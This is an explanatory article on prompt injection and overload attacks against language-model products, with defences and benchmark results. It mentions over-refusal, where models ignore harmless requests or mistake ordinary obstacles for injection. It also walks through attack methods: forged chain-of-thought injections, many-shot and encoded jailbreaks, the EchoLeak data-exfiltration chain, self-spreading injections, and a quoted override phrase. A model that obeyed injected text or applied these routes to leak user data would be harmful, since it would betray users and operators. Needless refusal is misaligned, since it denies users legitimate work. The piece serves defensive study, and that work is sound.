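# Prompt injection and structural overload attacks on language models: how they differ and how each is defended against

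## How a deployed language model receives text, and where the two kinds of attack enter

A large language model is a program that continues text, one small piece at a time. Companies build products around these models, such as chatbots, coding tools, and assistants that read mail and act on it. Prompt injection and structural overload are two families of attack on these products. Prompt injection is text that gets a model to follow an attacker's instructions instead of its developer's or user's. A structural overload attack depends on an input's length, how software splits it into pieces, or how much computation it requires. Both kinds reach the model as ordinary input, so this section follows one request through a working product to show where they differ.

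### One request to an email assistant

Suppose a user asks an email assistant to "summarize today's mail and put any meetings in my calendar." The assistant is an agent, a model that calls tools (here an inbox and a calendar) to carry out a task. Before the model runs, the product's software gathers the system prompt, the descriptions of the tools, any earlier turns of the conversation, and the new request. The system prompt holds the developer's standing instructions, such as never to send a message without asking.

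The model itself works on numbers, so a program called the tokenizer cuts the text into tokens: units, often parts of words, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary. Tokenizers differ in where they cut. A typical one might turn "Forward the invoice to bookkeeping." into seven tokens:

Forward | the | invoice | to | book | keeping | .

Common words tend to take one token each, while rarer words take several. Odd spelling raises the count. If someone types "i n v o i c e", a human reader sees the same word, but the model gets about seven tokens instead of one. From here on, "encoding" means the particular tokens that represent a text.

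The tokens also have to show who wrote each part of the text. The chat template does this with a fixed format that joins system, user, assistant and tool messages into one sequence. As Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, the template marks the start and end of each message with control tokens, which are reserved for this purpose, and puts the name of the role right after the opening one. Only the template can insert a control token. If a user or a web page supplies the same characters as text, the tokenizer turns them into several ordinary tokens. A model could therefore in principle identify the source of any passage by finding the last control token before it and reading the role beside it. Edelman and colleagues found that in practice models also rely on style and layout, which can lead to role confusion, where a model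 mistakes text from one source for text from another.

The whole sequence has to fit into the context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can take into account at once. The window covers input and output together, according to *LLM04*, an entry in the 2023–24 list of security risks from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP). A very full inbox therefore leaves less room for the answer. When the text exceeds the window, the developer has to choose whether the product refuses, cuts or condenses it.

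A product may have a guard model, a separate and usually smaller model that checks inputs or outputs for attacks or harmful content. In the email assistant, it might check the user's request, each message from the inbox, the draft answer, or all of them. Every check adds time and cost, so developers have to choose what to check. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) includes such detectors among the mitigations in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, but warns that attackers can target the detector too and that it may fail on the same inputs as the model it monitors.

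The server then runs the model on the input, processing the tokens largely in parallel and relating each one to those before it. It stores intermediate results for every token in what is called the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to repeat the work. The model applies the same computation to instructions as to the material it is asked to work on. It gives an instruction in the system prompt more weight than one in a stranger's email signature mostly because it was trained to.

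The model writes more slowly than it reads because it produces one token at a time. The server adds each token to the sequence and runs the model again to produce the next, until the model emits a control token that ends the message or reaches a limit the developer has set. A short question can therefore take a lot of computation if it leads to a long answer.

In the email assistant, the model probably starts by writing a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a function and its arguments, such as a request to list today's messages. The model cannot open the inbox itself, so the product's software parses the call, runs it, and appends the result to the sequence as a tool message. The model then reads the longer sequence and writes again, perhaps calling the calendar this time. NIST defines an agent by this loop, in which software repeatedly prompts a model, acts on its output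 and feeds the results back. One sentence from the user can cause the software to run the model a dozen times, each time on a longer sequence.

Strangers can put text in front of the model through tool messages. Anyone who knows the user's email address can do it, and Edelman and colleagues give the example of an email that instructs the agent reading it to wire money to a certain bank account. This is indirect prompt injection, because the attacker plants the text in material that the model reads for someone else. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the text into the conversation. NIST traces many such weaknesses to the lack of separate channels for instructions and data. It compares the flaw to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text from, say, a web form runs as a database command.

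Structural attacks can act at more points than prompt injection because many steps depend on the number of tokens. The tokenizer splits a huge or strangely spelt email into more tokens, which fill more of the context window and may exceed the guard model's input limit. Reading them takes more compute, and so does writing if the email triggers a long answer or more tool calls.

### A test for telling them apart

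A tester can identify which kind of attack a hostile text contains by changing its meaning and its form separately. The tester first rewords the text to say something else, keeping its length and encoding as close as possible to the original. If the attack stops working, it is semantic, because it depended on what the text meant. The tester then returns to the original text and changes its length or encoding while keeping the meaning. If that stops the attack, it is structural.

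The email about the wire transfer is a semantic attack because it depends on what the instruction means. If an equally long sentence about lunch replaced the instruction, the email would no longer contain an attack. Making the instruction somewhat longer or shorter would not remove the danger if it still asked for the transfer. In one scenario from OWASP's 2023–24 entry, an attacker tries to slow a service down by repeatedly submitting documents that almost fill the context window. This attack is structural because it depends on the documents' length. Changing their subject from tax law to gardening would not reduce the strain, but condensing each one to a page would remove it.

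Some attacks fail under either change. In many-shot jailbreaking, an attacker fills the prompt with invented dialogues in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. The attack works only if the dialogues show compliance and there are many of them. Length should include the length of the output, so a request for an extremely long answer is also a mixed case. Rewording the request can eliminate the extra computation, but capping the output also prevents most of it without changing the request.

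A flood of short, normal questions is an attack only because of the number of requests. No single text in it is hostile, so the test does not flag it. This is ordinary denial of service, which websites faced long before language models existed, and it falls outside both definitions.

The test works less well on text that has no meaning to hold constant. Some attackers use algorithms to search for strings of tokens that break a model's safety behaviour. *LLM Jailbreak*, a page from MITRE, a US nonprofit that catalogues attack techniques, notes that these strings can be nonsense. NIST lists retokenizing, which means cutting the same characters into different tokens, as one defence. If retokenizing alone defeats a nonsense string, the string counts as structural, but if it doesn't, the test can't clearly classify the string.

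### What an attack exploits and what it harms

The test sorts attacks by what they exploit, which may be meaning, length, encoding or the amount of computation an input requires. Attacks also differ in what they harm: control of the model, the secrecy of the data it can see, or the availability of the service to other people. NIST classifies attacks first by harm, under the names integrity, privacy and availability. It adds a fourth goal, misuse, for attackers who want the model to produce what its owner forbids. Several techniques appear more than once in NIST's chart because they can serve more than one goal.

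Many semantic attacks take control of the model and many structural attacks take down servers, but a short injected instruction can also harm availability. NIST describes three ways, all of which exploit the instruction's meaning. The instruction can tell the model to carry out a time-consuming task before it answers. It can tell the model not to use its search tool, which disables part of the product. Or it can have the model replace characters in retrieved text with lookalikes, so that later calls to other software fail.

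MITRE's *Agentic Resource Consumption* covers a version of this for agents. The attacker's text causes the agent to make needless tool calls, or to hand tasks back to itself in a loop, until the budget runs out. On a bill or a server dashboard, the result could look the same as the effect of an oversized input, but it happens because the model followed an instruction in the text.

The form of a text, such as its length or encoding, can also make a model break its rules. Many-shot jailbreaking does this with length. NIST describes other jailbreaks in which the attacker writes a forbidden request in Base64 (a scheme that turns data into plain letters and digits) or in Morse code. The model can still understand the request, but its safety training did not include examples like it. The model may refuse the same request when it is written in plain English.

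One harm fits badly under the three headings. MITRE's *Cost Harvesting* describes attackers who drive up a victim's use of a pay-per-use AI service to hurt the victim financially. If the service automatically adds machines under heavy load, it may stay up while the bill grows, so an operator who watches only for outages would miss the attack.

Defenders need different measures for the exploit and the harm. A limit on tool calls contains the damage from an injection that makes the model loop, but the injection remains in place and can still cause other harm. A filter that looks for planted instructions won't detect an overload attack that consists of a thousand pages of harmless prose.

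### Official names for the two kinds

"Structural overload" is an umbrella term, not a standard one, for attacks that official lists classify under different categories. The closest official name is "context overload attack". IBM's *Context overload attack risk for AI*, a 2025 page of the company's AI risk atlas, defines it as overloading a prompt with excessive tokens, such as many-shot examples, so that the model becomes vulnerable. This definition covers the use of long inputs to change a model's behaviour, but not inputs that only exhaust computing capacity, which the security lists classify under denial of service or resource consumption.

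OWASP has broadened its heading for structural overload attacks. The 2023–24 entry, "model denial of service", covers inputs that exceed the context window, sequences with unusual spelling that consume extra resources, and repeated long inputs. It recommends strict input limits based on the window. The next edition's entry, *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, covers applications that let users run excessive and uncontrolled computation. Its listed risks include denial of service, financial loss, and the theft of a model by copying its behaviour. This entry only partly matches structural overload, which has little to do with that kind of model theft.

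OWASP (2026) dates the newer edition of its list August 3, 2026. The version in Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* ranks prompt injection first and unbounded consumption sixth, up from tenth in 2025. In its September announcement, OWASP said it had checked the experts' judgment against thousands of real incidents when setting priorities. That makes the order somewhat more informative than a poll of specialists, though it doesn't measure how often either attack succeeds.

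The matching categories in the main catalogues are these:

| Catalogue | Nearest to prompt injection | Nearest to structural overload |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP, 2023–24 | Prompt Injection (LLM01) | Model Denial of Service (LLM04) |
| OWASP, 2025 | Prompt Injection (LLM01) | Unbounded Consumption (LLM10) |
| OWASP's 2026 list | Prompt injection (first) | Unbounded consumption (sixth) |
| NIST, 2025 | Direct and indirect prompt injection | Increased computation, under availability |
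| MITRE ATLAS, July 2026 | LLM Prompt Injection | Denial of AI Service; Cost Harvesting |

The last row comes from MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of techniques attackers use against AI systems. *ATLAS* splits cost harvesting into floods of simple queries, small numbers of very demanding ones, and the agent loops described above. Only the demanding queries are clearly structural. They include long inputs and "sponge examples", which are crafted to use as much energy and time as possible. MITRE also rates the maturity of each technique, with prompt injection "Realized", denial of AI service "Demonstrated" and cost harvesting only "Feasible". This suggests that many more real attacks have been recorded on the semantic side.

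None of these catalogues divides attacks the way the test above does. For example, OWASP's denial-of-service entry includes a scenario in which a web page's text leads a browsing tool to request many more pages. This is prompt injection under the test, but OWASP classified it by the damage it causes.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to break its maker's safety rules, through either its wording or its structure. People often use the term interchangeably with prompt injection, and sources disagree on how the two relate. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* classes jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, while IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* treats them as different techniques. MITRE gives jailbreaks a separate entry, which includes altering a model's weights, a method that needs no prompt. NIST groups jailbreaks and direct prompt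 injection under direct prompting attacks, in which the attacker is the system's main user.

Distinguishing prompt injection from jailbreaking is more useful to a defender than grouping them, because the two cause harm in different ways. A prompt injection replaces someone else's instructions with the attacker's, and the requested action may be harmless in itself. Forwarding an invoice, for example, is a normal task for an email assistant and breaks no safety rule. The harm is that a stranger asked for it and the user did not. When someone jailbreaks a chatbot into explaining how to make a weapon, the request does come from the user, but its content is dangerous. Safety training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests will therefore do little to stop it from forwarding the invoice.

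The two can also occur together. An attacker may include a jailbreak in a planted email to get the assistant to do something it would refuse to do even for its own user.

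## Prompt injection: how wording redirects a model

A model reads instructions and data in one sequence, and it learns what the chat template's labels mean only through training. Because it learns this imperfectly, an assistant can follow instructions in a stranger's email.

### Why a model obeys text it was meant only to read

An early language model asked "What is 1+1?" might have replied "What is 2+2?", since another question is a plausible continuation (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026, *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*). Users got around this by typing "User:" and "Assistant:" in front of the lines, which made an answer the likely continuation. AI companies later replaced the typed names with chat template labels and trained their models on requests followed by good answers. They added more roles, such as one for tool output, as products needed them.

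The resulting model responds to instructions in general, and often it should follow instructions in other people's text. Suppose the user asks the email assistant to open a message from a hotel and do what it takes to confirm the booking. The message says to reply with an arrival time. This instruction comes from a stranger and appears inside a tool message, but the user wants the assistant to follow it. A model that ignored every command in its tool output would resist most injections, but it would fail at this task and at following the set-up steps in a software manual. So the model has to judge whether an instruction serves the user's request, and attackers write text to influence that judgement.

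The programmer Simon Willison named the weakness prompt injection in September 2022. The same year, Perez and Ribeiro described two uses of it (summarized in *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral, 2025). In goal hijacking, the model performs the attacker's task, and in prompt leaking, it reveals its hidden instructions or data. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the indirect form with hidden text on a web page that caused a chatbot to override its system's rules.

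### Role confusion

Edelman and colleagues found that models rely partly on style to tell who wrote a text. Ye and colleagues measured the extent of this reliance inside the model using a probe, a small classifier that uses the numbers a model computes for each token to estimate which role the model has assigned to that token.

Building such a probe takes some care. In ordinary conversations, text with a user label also sounds like a user, so a probe trained on them might learn the style and miss the label. The researchers therefore took passages of plain web text and wrapped each one, unchanged, in the labels of five roles: system, user, assistant, tool, and the model's own reasoning. Because the words were identical, the probe could learn only the trace that the label leaves. For a token *t* with internal state *h*, it gives a probability for every role, for example:

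Userness(*t*) = P(user | *h*)

The researchers first tried the probes on a short conversation about gardening, using OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. With the correct labels, the model's reasoning scored 85% as reasoning, while the user's and assistant's words scored 3% and 5%. The reasoning still scored 83% after the researchers deleted all the labels. They then labelled the whole conversation as user text, and the reasoning scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text.

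An agent reading a hostile email faces a similar conflict, because the email contains a command written in a user's style but labeled as tool output. To reproduce this, Ye and colleagues gave four models the users' words from 200 real conversations under tool labels. The words still scored between 76% and 88% as user text, and never above 20% as tool output.

These scores also track what agents do. In a further test, an agent had to summarize a web page that contained a command to upload a file of secrets. The command stayed the same over 1,000 attempts, but the text around it came from 212 templates, some of which simply declared that the user had written what followed. When the command scored lowest on Userness, 2% of attacks succeeded. When it scored highest, 70% did. Templates that named the user as the author made up 24% of the set and all of the top 5% by Userness. (Forged role markers,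 which imitate the chat template itself, exploit the same confusion.)

An attacker can redirect a model by forging its reasoning. Many current models write working notes, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and are trained to act on the conclusions in those notes. Ye and colleagues had a second model write fake notes in the target model's style that justified a harmful request, then put them in the user's message. Without these notes, six OpenAI models complied with at most 4% of harmful requests, whether asked directly or with standard jailbreaks. With them, the three GPT-5 models complied with 17% to 52%, and the other three with more than 80%. The method also worked on agents. Ordinary injections on a web page succeeded at most 2% of the time on all but one of the models tested, and adding forged notes raised this to between 56% and 70%.

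Absurd forged arguments worked about as often as plausible ones (60% against 63%). Some of the notes, for example, claimed that a drug recipe was fine because the user was wearing a green shirt. But when the researchers had the notes reworded to keep the argument and drop the style, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. If success had depended on the argument, its quality should have mattered more and the style less.

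The evidence is weaker for the largest commercial systems, because the probes need access to a model's internals and Ye and colleagues used them on four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters. The link between Userness and successful attacks is also a correlation, so a template that claims to speak for the user might work for some other reason. But the link held when they compared only templates that declared the same role.

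An early version of GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained to attack its other models, produced a very similar attack that OpenAI calls a fake chain of thought. In MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026), an OpenAI researcher compares it to telling someone that 1+1=3 and that they have already checked. The attack worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026). OpenAI then trained later models on GPT-Red's attacks, and the success rate fell below 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

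Researchers disagree about what such a drop means. A model can resist an injection because it identifies the text as coming from a web page, or because the text resembles attacks from its training. Ye and colleagues think current models mostly do the second, which leaves them vulnerable to untried wording. They also argue that this kind of resistance causes other problems. A model that learns to discount anything that sounds like reasoning must also discount its own reasoning, and an agent that treats every upload as suspicious will sometimes refuse one its user wants. The drop on GPT-5.6 Sol is large and useful, but it can't show which kind of resistance the model learned.

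### The comparison with SQL injection

NIST's comparison with SQL injection is natural, but the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks it is dangerous because programmers know how to prevent SQL injection, which makes prompt injection sound solvable too. Its technical director for platforms research, who signs as David C, made this argument in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*.

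SQL is the language programs use to query databases, and SQL injection works when a website pastes a visitor's input, such as a surname, straight into a command. Programmers prevent this with parameterized queries, which send the database a command with a blank in it and send the surname separately. The database treats whatever goes into the blank as a value, even if it looks like a command. This works against attacks nobody has seen before because it doesn't depend on recognizing them.

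David C argues that a language model cannot separate commands from data as a database does, because it only predicts the next token from the tokens so far. Developers can mark the data, train the model to give it less weight, or scan it for attacks, but these measures impose a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. He is especially wary of filters that block known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", because attackers can reword them endlessly.

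He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using privileges they don't have themselves. Programmers can usually fix this flaw in an ordinary program, but they may not be able to fix it in a language model. If they can't, they should assume that anyone whose text reaches the model may be able to use every tool it has, and choose its tools accordingly.

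The chat template's control tokens mark where each message begins, and a correctly built product prevents outsiders from inserting them. This partly resembles a parameterized query, but a database enforces its boundary by construction, while a model treats a label as one more clue about the source. In the experiments of Ye and colleagues, style usually outweighed the label. They tested particular models and leave open whether different training or design could make the labels binding. David C also hedges, writing of a "good chance" that no full fix will ever come. His argument is a convincing warning against relying on a guarantee that today's models can't give, but it doesn't show that a model with a firmer boundary is impossible.

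OpenAI made a similar concession in December 2025, saying that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The history of SQL injection is not reassuring either, even though a complete fix was available. David C writes that the attacks peaked around 2010, when SQL was already a core part of many websites, and that safer defaults made them rare only after a decade of breaches.

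### EchoLeak, from incoming email to leaked data

The best-documented case in a working product is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), which affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an employee's mail and files. Aim Security found it in January 2025. An attacker needed no account at the target company and no help from anyone inside. Reddy and Gujral reconstruct the attack from Aim's published research.

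The attack began with an email to an employee. The email contained no malware or suspicious attachment, so ordinary mail security was unlikely to stop it. Microsoft also ran a guard model to detect prompt injection, but the attacker had phrased the instructions as a routine business request to the employee, and the guard model let them through. The attacker also included an instruction that any answer should not mention the email.

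The attacker's email had no effect until the employee asked Copilot a question about their work. Copilot then searched for relevant material, found the email, and put its instructions into the same input sequence as confidential internal documents.

The model followed the instructions, picking out sensitive details from the material in front of it and writing them into a web address in its answer. Copilot could not send email on its own, but it didn't need to, because when a browser requests an address, the server receives the whole address, including any data in it.

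Microsoft had foreseen this and removed external links from Copilot's answers. However, the filter recognized only the usual way of writing a link, so the attacker had the model use a less common one. The employee would still have had to click the link, so the attacker had the model present the address as an image, which the chat window loads automatically.

The last barrier was a browser rule that allowed images only from a list of approved domains, which did not include the attacker's. But the list did include a Microsoft Teams service that fetches outside pages on request. The image request went to Teams, which passed it on to the attacker's server along with the data. The employee saw at most what looked like a broken image.

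Only the first of these failures, at the guard model, involved the meaning of the text. The link filter and the list of approved domains had ordinary gaps that web developers routinely fix, and rules on outbound links can stop such leaks even after the model has followed the attacker's instructions. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and disclosed it publicly on June 11.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated EchoLeak's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft knew of no customers attacked this way. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, meaning that researchers made it work on a real product, not that criminals had used it.

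*Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw, much like EchoLeak, that was discovered in the same product in February 2024. An injected email caused Copilot to gather data from the inbox and hide it in a link. The attack worked only if the user clicked the link, and Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024.

The later ShadowLeak case shows how a leak can escape a company's own monitoring. Researchers emailed visually hidden instructions to a Gmail account connected to ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. The agent could find data in the inbox and send it out by visiting an attacker's URL that contained the data. *Compositional Threat Analysis* explains that the request came from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser and the company's security software might have had no trace of it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025, and again there were no known victims.

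More recent tests have produced injections that spread. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that OpenAI's testers, using simulated tools, found texts that made an agent pursue the attacker's goal and copy the injection into its email replies, files and Slack posts. Another agent that read those would receive the same instructions from a colleague's assistant.

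### Resistance rates in the laboratories' own tests

AI companies publish injection results in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and safety tests. OpenAI's most recent card is *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (October 7, 2026). Its results appear in Bao Yilong's *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. GPT-6 Sol, the version for paying users, scored 99.99% on direct attacks and 97.13% on indirect attacks. The direct attacks test the instruction hierarchy, which ranks a developer's instructions above a user's and a user's above a web page's.

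TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the equivalent figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model. Anthropic's July 2026 results for Claude Opus 5 include an outside benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, which Schneier quotes in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). According to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), the benchmark consists of 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and graphical interfaces. The table converts all the scores to attack success rates.

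| Model | Test | Attack success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI, direct | 0.01% | Bao |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI, indirect | 2.87% | Bao |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI, direct | 0.21% | Bao |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI, indirect | 4.20% | Bao |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, direct, by GPT-Red | about 0.05% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, indirect | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, indirect, within 15 attempts | 20.0% | Schneier |
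| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, indirect, 1 attempt | 0.2% | Schneier |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, indirect, within 15 attempts | 2.0% | Schneier |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic, browser, model alone | 3.7% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic, browser, with safeguards | 0% | The Decoder |

The three rows for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much its failure rate depends on the test. It fails against one direct attack in 2,000, against roughly one indirect attack in 27, and in a fifth of Gray Swan's cases when the attacker has 15 tries. The direct figure is almost irrelevant to an email assistant, since the danger comes from the inbox. OpenAI used GPT-Red both to train and to test these models, so the GPT-Red scores probably overstate somewhat how well they would resist an attacker who uses different methods.

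Claude Opus 5 did best on the Gray Swan test. Attacks on Muse Spark, the strongest model from any other company, succeeded within 15 attempts in 16.5% of cases. Google's figures come from an older Gray Swan comparison, from November 2025. Attack success rates in that comparison were as high as 92% in a group of rivals to Claude Opus 4.5 that included Gemini 3 Pro, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Rates have fallen so much since then that this number is a poor guide to Google's current models.

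The 0% result in the browser test is for the whole product, which combines the model with Anthropic's safeguards. These scan what the model reads for hidden instructions and check risky actions before they run, and an attacker has to get past both. Without the safeguards, Opus 5 did worse than Sonnet 5, at 3.7% against 0.93%. The test had only 129 scenarios, so even if the safeguards failed in 2.3% of such scenarios, a run with no failures would still happen about one time in 20.

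Models can also be too quick to suspect prompt injection. Bao reports that OpenAI said its models sometimes mistook obstacles in other safety tests for prompt injection. Ye and colleagues warned about this kind of misplaced suspicion, though a few mistakes in tests don't show how often it affects users.

### What a 2.87% failure rate means over fifty attempts

An attacker who fails with one email can send another. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

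1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

GPT-6 Sol scored 97.13% on indirect attacks, so the chance that a single attempt succeeds is *p* = 0.0287. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is 1 − 0.9713⁵⁰, or about 77%. The risk is therefore rather high for an inbox that anyone can write to, since an attacker can send many emails.

But real attempts are not independent. In the November 2025 comparison, 4.7% of single attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 38% chance of succeeding within 10 tries and a 99% chance within 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%, probably because the 4.7% is an average over scenarios that differ widely. Attacks succeed quickly in some scenarios and hardly ever in others, and repeating a similar attack in a resistant scenario adds little.

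Willison describes an informal trial with a far more lopsided outcome. Outsiders tried to extract a secret from an email assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6, whose system prompt forbade revealing the secret in response to anything in an email. None of the 6,000 attempts succeeded. If each attempt had independently had a one-in-1,000 chance of success, the probability that all would fail would have been about one in 400.

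A skilled attacker succeeds more often because it learns from each failure. GPT-Red, for example, sends a prompt, observes the response and revises. Help Net Security reports that in OpenAI's tests on GPT-5.1, it succeeded in 84% of scenarios it had not trained on, while human testers succeeded in only a small share. After practising in simulation, it also attacked a real vending machine run by an AI agent in OpenAI's office and achieved all three of its goals: it cut one item's price to $0.50, listed an expensive new item at the same price, and cancelled another customer's order.

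The 77% figure is therefore only an illustration. It is probably too high for fifty variations on one weak idea and may be too low for fifty attempts by something like GPT-Red. Willison was surprised that all 6,000 attempts failed, and he credits the laboratories' training with real progress. He still advises against deploying a system in which a successful injection could do irreversible damage.

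## Training models and filters to resist injected instructions

A developer can try to stop injections by training the model further, marking in the prompt which text comes from outside, or putting a detector in front of the model. Each approach has some success against attacks its designers had already seen, but an attacker who adapts to the defence usually does far better. Several defences also stop the agent from finishing its user's work.

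### AgentDojo, the usual test

Many of the figures below come from AgentDojo, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) that Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. It gives an agent simulated tools in four settings: an office workspace, Slack, travel booking and banking. Each test pairs one of 97 ordinary user tasks, such as paying the bill described in a file, with one of 35 tasks that an attacker wants done. The software hides the attacker's text in something the agent will read, then lets the agent run. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *AutoDojo* that the agent's tool calls change the simulated accounts, so the benchmark scores what the agent did and not only what it wrote.

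Researchers usually report the attack success rate alongside the share of user tasks the agent finishes, with and without an attack. They need both measures because an agent that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero but is useless, while an agent that pays the user's bill as asked may also send money to the attacker.

### Ranking instructions by their source

Under the instruction hierarchy, a model given conflicting instructions follows the developer's over the user's, and the user's over any in outside text. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues introduced this ranking in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) and trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow it. OpenAI has since added a rank above the developer's for its own system message.

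Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, write the rule as a shrinking set of acceptable responses. Let *B*₀ be all possible responses, and let *Cᵢ* be the responses that satisfy the instructions of role *i*, counting down from the highest rank. Then:

*Bᵢ* = *Bᵢ*₋₁ ∩ *Cᵢ* if at least one response remains; otherwise *Bᵢ* = *Bᵢ*₋₁

If a user asks for Spanish, the model chooses a Spanish response from those the system prompt allows. If a user asks for a PIN that the system prompt requires the model to keep secret, no response can satisfy both instructions, so the model ignores the user's request.

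Read literally, this rule blocks only instructions that conflict with others. If an email tells the assistant to forward an invoice, and nobody has forbidden forwarding invoices, the rule allows it. Wallace and colleagues avoided this problem by telling the model to disregard unrelated instructions as well as contradictory ones. For web pages and tool results, they went further and had the model ignore every instruction. That is safer, but it rules out tasks like the hotel booking.

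Wallace and colleagues used other models to generate their training data. To teach cooperation, they split requests such as "write a 20 line poem in Spanish" into pieces, placed the pieces at different ranks, and rewarded the model for answering the whole request. To teach resistance, they had an attacking model write injections and trained the target to answer as if it had never seen them. Resistance to attempts to extract the system prompt improved by 63%, but the training also made the model sometimes refuse or ignore harmless requests.

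Guo and colleagues, also at OpenAI, updated the method for GPT-5-Mini. An attacking model now revises each attack against GPT-5-Mini during training, and short Python programs grade the responses because a model judge can be fooled. Average robustness over 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Robustness rose from 44% to 100% on OpenAI's internal, fixed set of injections against agents, but only from 88% to 91% on CyberSecEval 2, a published benchmark. The perfect score may therefore be due as much to the choice of injections in the internal set as to the model's robustness.

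This made the model slightly worse for users. Its win rate in chat comparisons with OpenAI's older o1 fell from 71% to 66%, and a score for the style users prefer fell from 0.46 to 0.40. The decline would have been much larger without training tasks that penalize needless refusals. When Guo and colleagues left those tasks out, helpfulness in their safety tests fell from 0.77 to 0.61.

The hierarchy also makes it more important for the software around the model to label text correctly. *When Context Gets Root*, a 2026 study of such software, points out that this kind of training gives more influence to any text with a privileged label. If the software mistakenly gives a stranger's email that label, the training makes the model more likely to follow instructions in the email.

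### Training on poisoned examples

StruQ, short for structured queries, separates the instruction from the data with reserved delimiters. Software deletes any copies of those delimiters from incoming text, and the developer fine-tunes the model (trains it further on a narrower set of examples) to answer correctly when the data contains an injected command. SecAlign keeps the delimiters and the deletion step, as *May I have your Attention?* (2025) explains, but trains the model to prefer one answer over another.

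In an example from *SecAlign* (2024), the instruction is to write a Python function, and the data specifies that the function should determine whether a number is prime. The injected text is "Do dinosaurs exist?" The preferred answer is the function, and the rejected one is about dinosaurs. A program can make thousands of such poisoned inputs by joining strings from existing datasets, with no human labelling.

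The model learns from these pairs through direct preference optimization. Let *x* be the poisoned input, *y*⁺ the preferred answer, *y*⁻ the rejected one, π the model in training and π₀ a frozen copy of the original. Training minimizes:

−log σ( β [ log π(*y*⁺|*x*)/π₀(*y*⁺|*x*) − log π(*y*⁻|*x*)/π₀(*y*⁻|*x*) ] )

Here σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the effect. The loss falls as the model favours the good answer over the bad one more strongly than it did before training.

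Both methods brought the success rate of hand-written attacks close to 0%. Their successor, Meta-SecAlign, adds a separate message role for untrusted text, with almost no loss of ability. *SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026) measured an average score of 88.5% over seven benchmarks with Meta-SecAlign and 88.1% without it.

They also found a weakness in the training signal. A hijacked model often answers the user's question properly and then adds what the attacker wanted, but preference training scores each answer as a whole. Their own method, SecOPD, scores every token. The model answers the poisoned input, and a frozen copy of the original model rates the same tokens after reading a clean version of the input. For token *z* at position *t*, the score is:

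*A*ₜ = log π₀(*z*ₜ | clean input, earlier tokens) − log π(*z*ₜ | poisoned input, earlier tokens)

If a token makes sense only because of the injection, the frozen copy assigns it a low probability and the score is negative. The method needs a clean version of every poisoned input, which a developer has only during training.

Peng and colleagues tested SecOPD with *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026), a tool that trains an attacking model against one chosen target by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). Within ten tries, the attacking model succeeded on 94.0% of examples against Meta-SecAlign and 9.0% against SecOPD. That is a large improvement, though the attacker only had to get extra text into a written answer. Agents may be harder to protect. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, ran a different search attack on 40 AgentDojo pairs and hijacked the SecOPD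 model on 12 of them (30%). They had chosen pairs known to be vulnerable, so the 30% rate doesn't apply to ordinary tasks, but it shows that attacks on SecOPD can succeed more than 9.0% of the time.

### Marking untrusted text

In spotlighting, which needs no training data, the product's software wraps outside text in delimiters, and the prompt tells the model to treat the enclosed text as data. A related method, sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the outside text. Developers can use either method with a commercial model they cannot retrain, and the direct overhead is a few extra tokens.

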